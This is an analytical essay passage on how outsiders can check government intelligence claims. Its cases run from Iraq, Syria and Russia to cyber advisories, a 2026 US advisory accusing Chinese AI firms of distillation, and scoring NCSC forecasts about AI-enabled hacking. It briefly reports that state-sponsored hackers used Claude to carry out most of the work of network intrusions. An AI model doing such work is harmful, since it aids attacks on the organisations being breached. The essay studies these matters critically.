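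The intelligence was weak mostly because of its human sources. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) relied on five main sources in Iraq, and two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002 on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. After the war, MI6 withdrew one source's reports and came to doubt much of another's reporting. Two of the sources it still trusted had given less alarming reports all along.

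One of the withdrawn reports arrived on 11 September 2002, two days after the JIC's assessment, and reassured the dossier's drafters that Iraq was then producing chemical and biological agents. To protect the source, MI6 did not show the report to the defence ministry's experts, who were the officials best able to check it. Those experts were already questioning how certain the draft dossier sounded, and Butler found their concerns justified.

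Many governments believed that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, and Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, privately suspected it too. But they had not all reached that belief independently. The claim about mobile laboratories rested mainly on one defector, whose reports reached Britain through a foreign intelligence service, and MI6 could not question him until after the war. Because governments can share errors in this way, a joint statement signed by five governments is much weaker evidence than five independent assessments.

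Analysts also stopped treating the belief that Iraq had banned weapons as something evidence could overturn. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found little, British officials attributed this to Iraqi concealment and took Iraq's denials as further proof of deceit. According to the Iraq Inquiry, neither the JIC nor policymakers ever examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no such weapons. If officials count both finding weapons and failing to find them as signs of guilt, inspections cannot help them judge whether the weapons exist.

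### Error, selective release and politicisation

Politicisation means bending intelligence judgments, or their presentation, to suit a policy. Outsiders often use the word for any intelligence that was wrong and convenient, which includes honest error. Comparing the agencies' secret judgments with the evidence they had helps to distinguish the two. If the judgments go further than the evidence because policymakers pushed them there, the analysis is politicised; if analysts misread the evidence, it is an error. Comparing the public text with the secret judgments can reveal selective release, an intentionally misleading gap between them that bends the presentation even when the secret analysis is honest.

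Rovner gives an example from the Vietnam War of political pressure distorting intelligence analysis. Some US military officers, fighting a war of attrition, were confident that they were killing insurgents faster than the enemy could replace them. CIA analysts had reached different conclusions from captured documents and prisoner interrogations. The CIA's sources and methods were not the problem, but the White House made the agency back down because the military's more optimistic figure supported the government's public case. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Rovner argues that leaders are most tempted to do this when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and want the agencies' authority behind it.

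The Iraq inquiries mostly cleared officials of distorting the secret analysis. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and Silberman and Robb found no sign that political pressure had changed the American judgments. But Aldrich (2005), a historian of intelligence, argued that all four early British inquiries had narrow remits. Butler rejected that criticism of his own inquiry, pointing out that an earlier review of the Falklands War had not considered the reasons for fighting either. Silberman and Robb had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence.

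Officials can pressure analysts without giving an order. Senator Jay Rockefeller, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), pointed out that the president and senior officials had been making terrifying public statements about Iraq before the intelligence reached them. "This is pressure, folks," he said. An analyst who had heard the vice-president describe a threat on television would know which conclusion was welcome. It is hard to prove that such statements changed anyone's judgment, and equally hard to rule it out by asking analysts whether anyone pressured them.

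The evidence is much stronger on the public side. British and American leaders both expressed more certainty than their agencies had. In July 2003, after a former diplomat accused the White House of manipulating intelligence, the Bush administration gave parts of the secret estimate to a chosen reporter. Ten days later, it declassified eight pages. Those pages were fairer than the earlier summary because they contained dissents and caveats, but they came out four months after the war began.

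### Syria, 2013

Britain was far more careful the next time it published a JIC judgment in support of military action. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve agent killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later, Prime Minister David Cameron released a letter from the JIC's chairman, Jon Day. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible and found no plausible alternative. It had high confidence in everything except the motive, because it could not explain why the government would launch so large an attack then. Day cited video footage, other open sources, and a limited but growing body of secret intelligence, some of it too sensitive to publish.

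The letter resembled a format Butler's committee had considered after Iraq, in which the JIC publishes its own assessment with the usual caveats and leaves others to argue for the policy. The committee had warned that such a document might persuade fewer people. The same evening, the House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron conceded during the debate that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

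The judgment has held up well. United Nations inspectors confirmed within weeks that the rockets had carried sarin, though their mandate did not allow them to assign blame. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of them. In 2014 a separate United Nations inquiry found that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

The earlier false warning is not enough to explain why a correct one failed. An MP could accept every word of Day's letter and still think that bombing Syria would do no good, and the Labour opposition wanted to hear from the inspectors first. But MPs did bring up Iraq, even though Cameron led a different party from Blair's, the JIC had a different chairman, and Day's letter had the hedging that the dossier lacked. When a government overstates its intelligence, its successors may be the ones who are disbelieved,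 which weakens the incentive to be careful.

### Russian interference in the 2016 election

On 6 January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published their assessment that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the American presidential election. They judged that Russian military intelligence had stolen and released Democratic Party emails, and that Putin had wanted to harm Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. The agencies said their conclusions matched those in the classified version, but that they had left out the full supporting information. Much of the evidence they published concerned the Russian television channel RT, and some of it dated from 2012.

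Unlike the Iraq summary, *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* disclosed a disagreement between agencies. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin had tried to help Trump, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The assessment also did not claim that Russia had changed any votes.

Later investigators confirmed the core of the January 2017 US intelligence assessment on Russian interference in the 2016 election, with much better public evidence. In July 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged twelve Russian officers with election-related hacking, naming their units and describing their methods. In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, judged the assessment sound and found no political pressure on its analysts. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had accepted in 2018 that Russia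 interfered, but disputed the agencies' analysis of what Putin wanted.

Two reviews released in July 2025 reopened that narrower dispute. The CIA's review criticised the rushed timetable and the unusually close involvement of agency heads, and argued that the judgment about helping Trump deserved only moderate confidence, but it did not overturn the assessment. Three weeks later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, declassified a longer report by House Republican staff. The report argued that this judgment had rested on a few weak reports, including an ambiguous sentence fragment. Gabbard went much further than either review, accusing Barack Obama's officials of a conspiracy against Trump.

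Outsiders could later check the claim about the hacking, and it has held up. The claim about Putin's intentions, whose evidence stayed secret for eight years, is still disputed. The 2025 releases also came from a government with a stake in the answer. Trump has since declassified more records about American elections, which he announced in a prime-time address. The Washington Examiner's *The biggest election vulnerability wasn’t in Trump’s declassified files* predicted months of argument over whether they proved what he claimed. Declassification does not show that a record is true, and in Columbia Gorge News a professor with nearly 30 years in American intelligence cautioned that a released record may be only a source's claim or a draft.

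### What surveys and experiments show

The case left Americans divided by party. Dudding cites a March 2019 poll in which most Republicans called the Russia investigation a "political witch hunt". Surveys from the University of Texas suggest that this kind of division extends to the agencies' work in general. Slick, Nguyen and Busby, in *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, report results from 1,000 American adults in each year, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points for the whole sample. Among other things, they asked whether the agencies were effective in helping the president to develop sound foreign policy:

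| | 2020, under Trump | 2024, under Biden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 79% | 54% | −25 points |
| Democrats | 49% | 85% | +36 points |

The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, but these swings are far too large to be chance. The agencies' performance cannot explain them either, because it could hardly have improved for one party and worsened for the other. As Slick and colleagues point out, the public sees almost nothing of this work, so respondents were probably rating the president. People agreed more on more basic questions. In 2024, 83% of respondents, including large shares of both parties, thought the agencies were effective at preventing terrorist attacks.

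These surveys measured opinions of the agencies, and a person can admire an agency and still doubt a particular claim. Dudding also cites a 2014 poll about a specific claim, in which 42% of respondents thought American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. People who believe this have no reason to trust the agencies less because of Iraq, so a false claim can leave the public misinformed for years while damaging the reputation of those who made it less than expected.

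There is less experimental evidence on how disclosing or withholding information affects credibility. Nyhan (2016), a political scientist, described research on official documents meant to refute a conspiracy theory. Readers who saw passages blacked out were more inclined to believe the theory than readers who saw the same visible text without the black marks, so the marks themselves must have made the difference. Nyhan connected the result with 28 secret pages about Saudi Arabia and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which fuelled claims of a cover-up until the government released them. These readers were judging a conspiracy theory, though, and a company board may react differently to a warning about hackers. An intelligence-led statement may also attract less suspicion than a redacted report, because it has no black marks to remind readers that something is missing.

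### Did Ukraine repair the damage?

Chilcot found the belief that ministers had exaggerated over Iraq had a "damaging legacy", including less trust in government statements (MPR News, *Iraq inquiry chief*, 2016). Nilsson writes, without citing polls, that the credibility of American intelligence suffered for decades. Iraq also affected how people received the warnings about Ukraine. Dylan and Maguire suppose that many people remembered 2002 and assumed governments were again spinning ambiguous intelligence.

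Then Russia invaded, and the warnings proved right. Dylan and Maguire are suitably cautious, suggesting only that this "may have rehabilitated British intelligence in the view of some sceptics". The Texas surveys, which began in 2017, offer a rough test for the United States, since a general recovery of trust should have appeared in them after February 2022. But the share of Americans who consider the agencies vital stayed at around six in ten throughout, and the share of Republicans who saw them as a threat to civil liberties peaked in 2022. The public as a whole does not seem to have revised its opinion, though some people surely did, and officials in allied governments had more reason to than most voters.

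Perhaps the correct warning that Russia would invade Ukraine should not have changed opinions of American intelligence much. If a good agency would have predicted the invasion correctly 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the agency is good at only 60% after one correct call. French and German doubts show that the call was not easy. But the same American agencies wrongly expected Russia to overrun Ukraine quickly. A few weeks into the war, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted to senators that he had misjudged the Ukrainians' will to fight.

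### Agency, government or subject

Audiences mostly judge a disclosure's credibility by the government releasing it. American partisans change their view of the agencies when the White House changes hands, and British MPs in 2013 held a Labour government's dossier against a Conservative prime minister. Skill at assessing threats seems to depend much more on the subject. Butler's committee praised the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear programme as thorough and balanced, but found its work on the country's chemical and biological weapons over the same years weaker. Nuclear programmes need large, distinctive plants, whereas a factory that makes pesticide or vaccine can also serve a weapons programme. In Washington, the CIA misread Iraq's aluminium tubes, while the Energy Department's nuclear scientists assessed them correctly.

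By this standard, the correct forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence that agencies can forecast AI capabilities. Agencies have counted tanks from the air for generations, and they can watch an army move its field hospitals into place before it attacks. They have no comparable history of predicting what AI models will be able to do, and much of the relevant knowledge belongs to private companies. Russia also already had a plan, which a spy or an intercepted call might reveal. Nobody has yet decided what next year's models will be able to do, so there may be no equivalent plan to discover. The officials who signed the June statement also lead cyber security agencies, so their record on software flaws and hacking groups is better evidence of their skill than their governments' correct judgments about Russian troops.

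The Iraq failure shows how caveats can drop out between the analyst and the public, which could happen on any subject. It is poor evidence that the agencies are wrong about AI. The British government changed its secret papers in response. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes evidence from Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) in 2002, that since 2004 the front page of every JIC assessment had carried a box setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. If the JIC has assessed AI and hacking for ministers, its paper presumably has such a box. The six agency heads put nothing like it in their statement, so readers cannot tell whether any caveats were lost.

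## What joint cyber advisories let outsiders check

The agencies behind the June statement also publish joint cyber advisories, which describe a hacking threat and advise on defence. Most advisories concern break-ins that have already happened. Intruders leave traces on the computers they enter, so people outside government can look for them and check part of what an advisory claims.

### How agencies put an advisory together

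An advisory usually begins when investigators from an agency or a security company examine a victim's hacked machines, compare them with machines at other victims, and work out how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts add any secret intelligence about who the intruders are. Officials decide which details they can release, and agencies in other countries may then add their names. Most public advisories are marked "TLP:CLEAR", the Traffic Light Protocol's label for information that anyone may share.

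The finished document typically has four parts. A network defender, such as a bank's security team, can check some of them much better than others:

| Part | What it contains | What a defender can check | What the defender must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The state, agency or company responsible | Whether other investigators name the same culprit | Most of the reasoning, especially where it rests on secret intelligence |
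| Techniques | How the intruders get in, move around and hide | Whether the method works, and whether anyone has used it on the defender's network | That the named group uses it |
| Technical indicators | Internet addresses, file fingerprints, commands | Whether they appear in the defender's own records | That they belong to the attacker |
| Mitigations | Settings to change, updates to install | Whether they stop the technique in a test | That this threat deserves priority over others |

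Indicators are the easiest part to check. A common kind is the file hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash, so a company can calculate the hashes of its own files and see whether any match the published list. Another kind is an internet address the intruders used. If the company finds that address in its records, it learns that something there contacted its network, but not who was responsible, because hackers often route their traffic through the routers of unsuspecting households and change addresses frequently. Finding no match also proves little, because the company may not have been a target.

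Agencies also use advisories to collect evidence. In the advisory in the American Hospital Association's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they ask readers to tell the FBI the date, time and place of any related incident, the type of activity and the equipment involved. If their list of indicators is wrong, the agencies should therefore hear about it, or at least notice that few readers report matches.

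### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 seven agencies from the Five Eyes countries published an advisory about a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The group was hard to describe with file hashes because it mostly used administrative tools already built into Windows, a practice called "living off the land". So the agencies printed the commands the intruders had typed, including one that copies the database in which a Windows network keeps its users' scrambled passwords. Defenders could search for these commands, but the agencies warned that system administrators run some of them for ordinary reasons, so a match called for investigation and did not prove a break-in.

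Microsoft published its own report the same day. It said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted critical infrastructure in Guam, where the United States has large military bases, and elsewhere in the country. Microsoft went further than the agencies about the group's purpose, assessing with moderate confidence that it was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The security company Secureworks, which had found the same intruders in its clients' networks and called them Bronze Silhouette, also published a report that day. Secureworks agreed that they were Chinese but described their work as espionage.

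The three accounts supported each other well on the attackers' methods but less well on their purpose. The agencies thanked both companies for contributing to the advisory, so the accounts were not fully independent. Still, each company had seen victims' networks itself.

The American agencies adopted the more alarming view of the group's purpose in a second advisory, on 7 February 2024. They assessed with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself inside the networks of American infrastructure so that it could disrupt them during a conflict. They reported that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They argued that the choice of targets and the intruders' behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. For example, the intruders had spent nine months moving through the network of a water utility, which has few secrets worth stealing. Readers can follow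 and dispute that argument, which they could not do with a bare conclusion. They still have to trust that the agencies described the victims accurately and did not leave out any with secrets worth stealing.

Agencies that write an advisory together can evidently still publish judgments they don't all share. Canada's cyber security centre judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but warned that disruption could spread across the border.

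More evidence came from people with their own access to the facts. In December 2023, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. The next month, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained the required court permission and removed the malware from hundreds of those routers. The electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, later identified itself as a victim, and the security company Dragos found that the intruders had been in its network for more than 300 days. None of this proves what the intruders meant to do. The nearest thing to proof is an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting in Geneva and linked it to American support for Taiwan. That report relied on unnamed Americans' interpretation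 of ambiguous remarks.

China publicly says that the United States invented Volt Typhoon. In April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a report arguing that the group was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power. The center had traced some of the file samples from the American advisory to internet addresses that a security company had associated with the gang. It said American agencies had made up the state connection to get money from Congress. In later reports, the center cited leaked CIA software that can disguise the origin of code.

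The centre could make this argument only because the agencies had published indicators, and others could then examine it. The argument is weak. A shared address does not show that two groups are the same, because different hackers often use the same rented or hijacked machines. Ransomware gangs also want to be noticed and paid, but these intruders stayed silent for years and demanded nothing. The leaked software shows that the CIA could disguise code, but Volt Typhoon's intrusions involved little code to disguise. The suspicion about budgets is harder to dismiss, but it does not explain what Lumen and the utility in Littleton found.

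### The telecommunications advisory of August 2025

The agencies used the same method on a larger scale on 27 August 2025, when CISA (2025), the American cyber security agency, issued an advisory with the NSA, the FBI and partners from a dozen other countries. It concerned Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had broken into networks around the world to feed an espionage system. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Cautions Companies on China-Sponsored Threats* (2025), the hackers concentrated on large backbone routers, which carry traffic for major telecommunications companies. Someone who controls such a router can copy the traffic passing through it.

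CISA said the advisory was based on investigations in several countries up to July 2025. The agencies also noted that the activity overlapped with what security companies had reported under names such as Salt Typhoon and RedMike, so a reader can compare the advisory with those reports point by point. The agencies listed the software flaws that the hackers had exploited, most of them already public, and an engineer can check a router for them in an afternoon. They also named three Chinese companies that they said supplied services to Chinese intelligence, a link that is much harder to confirm from outside.

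The day after the advisory came out, the two Dutch intelligence services that had signed it said they had confirmed part of the American findings with their own intelligence. Such corroboration is rare, and outsiders could not have inferred it from the signatures alone.

### Should governments have to show evidence?

Governments have no settled duty to publish evidence that outsiders can check. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries agreed that accusations that a state committed wrongful cyber acts "should be substantiated", but did not say how. American and British government lawyers have since argued that international law does not require a state to reveal the evidence behind an attribution.

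The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that a government that publicly accuses another state of a cyberattack should have to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The government could choose which evidence to release and protect the rest, as long as what it released was enough for that purpose. Eichensehr also wants many bodies, including companies and universities, to make attributions, and would let an international organisation add to them but not replace them. Errors would then be more likely to come out, and other states would have firmer facts from which to develop rules about acceptable behaviour.

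Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, who study cyber conflict, are more cautious in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021). They treat attribution as a policy choice in which a government must weigh what it knows about the operation and the attacker against the geopolitical situation, its allies' positions and the law. They argue that more public attribution is not always better and that governments often understand its risks poorly. They recommend that governments keep a consistent goal but judge the risks case by case. A fixed standard of evidence would fit poorly with that advice, because a government might stay silent about an attack when meeting the standard would be too risky.

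How serious that objection is depends on how often governments would face the choice. The Volt Typhoon advisories suggest that governments can meet Eichensehr's test fairly easily when companies can see the same intruders. The test is hardest to meet when only one agency's secret source knows who was responsible. Outsiders also have the most reason to doubt accusations based on such a source, so silence might sometimes be better.

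### Six companies accused of distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI used the format for a different kind of accusation, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

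The alleged activity did not require breaking into a network, and the evidence is in the records of the AI companies and of the cloud platforms and resellers that carried the requests. Far fewer people can therefore check this accusation than could look for Volt Typhoon.

The claims about routing are the most like a normal advisory. The agencies describe "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that pass requests on to American models while hiding where the requests came from. They also describe premium subscriptions that teams of developers share, and systems that switch to another route when one is blocked. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signs the agencies want companies to watch for, such as new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once and groups of accounts with similar payment details. An AI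 company can search its records for these signs, but it may also catch honest customers, because a business testing a model heavily can look much the same.

The agencies give only a loose total for volume, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) The agencies are much more specific about models, which they list for most of the six companies. Anyone can compare these lists with public release dates, and doing so reveals mistakes.

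The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but nobody outside Anthropic could have been distilling Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of the year. The list of 18 models for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

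These slips should lower a reader's confidence in the parts nobody can check, though they don't mean that the agencies invented the lists. A label like "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" looks like an entry in a reseller's menu, so someone may have carelessly copied genuine records. Even claims that outsiders can check may go unchecked. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and SecureWorld both repeated much of the DeepSeek list without commenting on the dates.

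The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report, which the agencies cite, that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. SecureWorld observed that the agencies offered no cost accounting of their own.

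### "The core" and "likely"

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale reflects how much effort a company put into distillation, but it doesn't measure how much its models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the Chinese companies are in a position to do. Outsiders can attempt a cruder test. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a policy paper from the University of Virginia, suggests distilling various models into newly trained ones to see what the new models pick up. The paper's case that DeepSeek probably used distillation rests mainly on the strong incentive to do so and the wide availability of the methods.

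The agencies also say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% on the American scale, although the agencies do not refer to the scale. As SecureWorld pointed out, they give no direct evidence of state direction, and awareness is a much weaker charge. It adds little for the later part of the period, because the Chinese government must have known about the allegation by September 2026. American companies had made it publicly in February, and American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The word "awareness" leaves open the more interesting questions of whether the government knew in late 2024 and whether it approved. Reuters found that, in official documents, the Chinese government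 encourages distillation as a technique but does not tell companies to distil American models.

### Where the evidence came from

Much of the advisory resembles what American AI companies had already published. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them with high confidence to three Chinese companies, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. For one of the three, DeepSeek, it said it had traced accounts to specific researchers.

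The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used these figures to estimate what the companies could have gained, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The same assumption gives these totals for each company:

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
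| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its own open model, Olmo 3. DeepSeek's use of Claude was small by comparison, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. The amounts for the other two companies could meaningfully improve a model late in training. The Claude figures cover only the use that Anthropic detected, so the true totals may be much higher.

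Some of Anthropic's details also appear in the advisory, including that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, the two documents are one piece of evidence on those points. The agencies may have confirmed them from other sources, but they do not say so.

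Other companies provide some independent support. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used resellers to hide their source (Taipei Times, 2026). A Just Security commentary treats this and Anthropic's account as parts of the same pattern, which is reasonable because the two companies are rivals and keep separate records. Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but it blamed researchers and companies "globally," so its report adds little to the case against China.

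All of these companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. Chinese developers offer many of their models free or at low prices, which the Taipei Times noted threatens companies that have spent billions on infrastructure and charge for access. Anthropic used its post to argue for export controls on chips, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's report as a self-assessment that made the company both victim and hero. CyberScoop pointed out that the companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists who say AI developers trained on their work without permission. Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available, but it printed totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt, without the internet addresses or account records that would let another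 company check the attribution.

Some of the best evidence comes from the accused side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and making 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws similar evidence from dozens of papers. The Chinese researchers had no reason to help an American case. Their papers confirm that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that they use fraudulent accounts or distil on anything like the scale alleged.

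Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the September charges groundless. But its spokesperson also called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. China mostly disputes whether the conduct is wrong in this case, whereas it denied that Volt Typhoon existed as described.

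### How much distillation explains

Critics of the advisory mostly accept that distillation is widespread but doubt that it accounts for China's progress. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, made this argument five months before the advisory in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She called the evidence of distillation strong but said distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies stay close behind American ones. Distillation can supply training data and shorten some stages of development, but it cannot copy a whole model. Toner thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including genuine innovation.

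Lambert's technical reason is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, which use most of the computing power. But Lambert also thinks distillation is an attractive substitute for scarce chips, because someone else's computers produce the data. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* makes the testable prediction that if distillation stopped for good, some companies would suffer a temporary setback, with the small independent ones hurt most.

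People with inside knowledge also disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, and some of the American companies that defend distillation aren't either. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell more chips to China. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the signatories of a July letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying.

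The published evidence gives the agencies a good case that Chinese companies distilled American models and made some effort to hide it. LawAI, a legal research group, reasonably describes what some of these companies appear to have done as "well beyond ordinary practice". The agencies' case that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy is much weaker, although this seems to be the claim they made most emphatically.

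### What could support a forecast

A forecast of AI capability cannot come with indicators such as addresses or file hashes, because those are traces of something somebody has already done. A model that has not been built has left no traces, and no search of a company's records can show what it will be able to do. An agency can publish evidence about today's models and how fast they have improved, then explain how it uses that evidence to forecast next year's capabilities. Outsiders could check the evidence and debate the reasoning.

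Published evaluations would be the starting point, but they would need to include more than a single score to be useful. Suppose an agency reports that a model broke into 11 of 20 practice networks. A reader would need to know when the test took place, how well defended the networks were, how much help people gave the model, and how many of the 20 an earlier model had broken into under the same conditions. The forecast of rapid change would have some support if the earlier figure was 3, but little if it was 10. Toner put test results first among the kinds of information that AI companies should share, and argued that companies could appropriately disclose most of what governments and the public need to know without harming their competitiveness. Companies currently decide for themselves what to release and when.

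Dated predictions would let outsiders test an agency's reasoning from the present to the future. A single prediction is a weak test, since a careless forecaster can be lucky. But if an agency gave an 80% chance to each of 20 separate events, about 16 should happen, and it would be hard to blame bad luck if only 9 did.

An agency that cannot publish its reasoning yet could publish a hash of its full assessment, using the same kind of hash that advisories use for malicious files. It would release the text once the secrets in it were no longer sensitive, and anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not changed. The agency would also have to announce how many assessments it had hashed this way. Otherwise, it could write several that contradicted each other and release only the one that turned out right.

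Independent testers could help sooner. Toner suggests that an outside auditor could work in an AI company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, so that sensitive material stays under the company's control. Such an auditor could see unreleased models, the best available guide to what will soon be on the market, and could say publicly whether a government's forecast was consistent with them, provided the auditor was free to report that it was not.

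Testing models through ordinary accounts may become harder, partly because of the distillation advisory. The agencies recommend that AI companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. SecureWorld reports that the agencies also want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But testers, like distillers, send a model thousands of similar questions, and a company may not be able to tell them apart. A tester mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers than other customers and could wrongly conclude that a government's warning was exaggerated.

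## Whether the published forecasts about AI came true

Some official forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one in January 2024 and another in May 2025, and both used the formal British probability terms. American intelligence agencies made a few claims about AI in their yearly threat assessments. The June 2026 forecast gives no probability or target date, so anyone scoring it must first decide what it predicted.

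A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If "almost certain" is taken as 97% and "unlikely" as 30%, an "almost certain" event that happens scores 0.0009, while an "unlikely" one that happens scores 0.49. A forecaster who makes mostly safe predictions can therefore get a good average despite doing badly on the only forecast anyone needed. For example, nine "almost certain" events and one "unlikely" event that all happen give an average of 0.05.

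### Britain's forecast to 2025

The first forecast was NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. These were its main judgments:

| Judgment, January 2024 | Probability word | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certainly | Serious attacks increased, but AI's share is unknown |
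| AI will make it easier to scout targets and trick people | Almost certainly | True |
| Only well-resourced groups will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely | Mostly true, with exceptions in 2025 |
| Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | No publicly known case |
| Capable groups will sell AI hacking tools to anyone who pays | Almost certain | True, and already happening in 2023 |

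The first judgment is the most important and the hardest to score. NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. By that test it was right, as the agency handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But attacks can also increase because more gangs are operating or more victims report them, so almost any bad year would meet the test, whether or not AI was the cause. *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, NCSC's announcement of a speech by its chief executive later in 2024, already stated that criminals were using AI to raise the volume and impact of attacks, but there the agency was assessing its own forecast.

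The forecast was weaker on what AI would do inside a victim's network. NCSC expected AI to give hackers little or no help in moving from one machine to the next, and expected such work to keep relying on human expertise. In November 2025, near the end of the two-year forecast period, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to run break-ins, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) described the approach as error-prone and noisy but sometimes successful.

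### Britain's forecast to 2027

The second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, runs "to 2027", which could mean the start or the end of that year. If it means the end, the forecast has twelve more months to come true.

| Judgment, May 2025 | Probability word | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make intrusions more effective and more frequent | Almost certainly | The first part is true; AI's effect on frequency is unknown |
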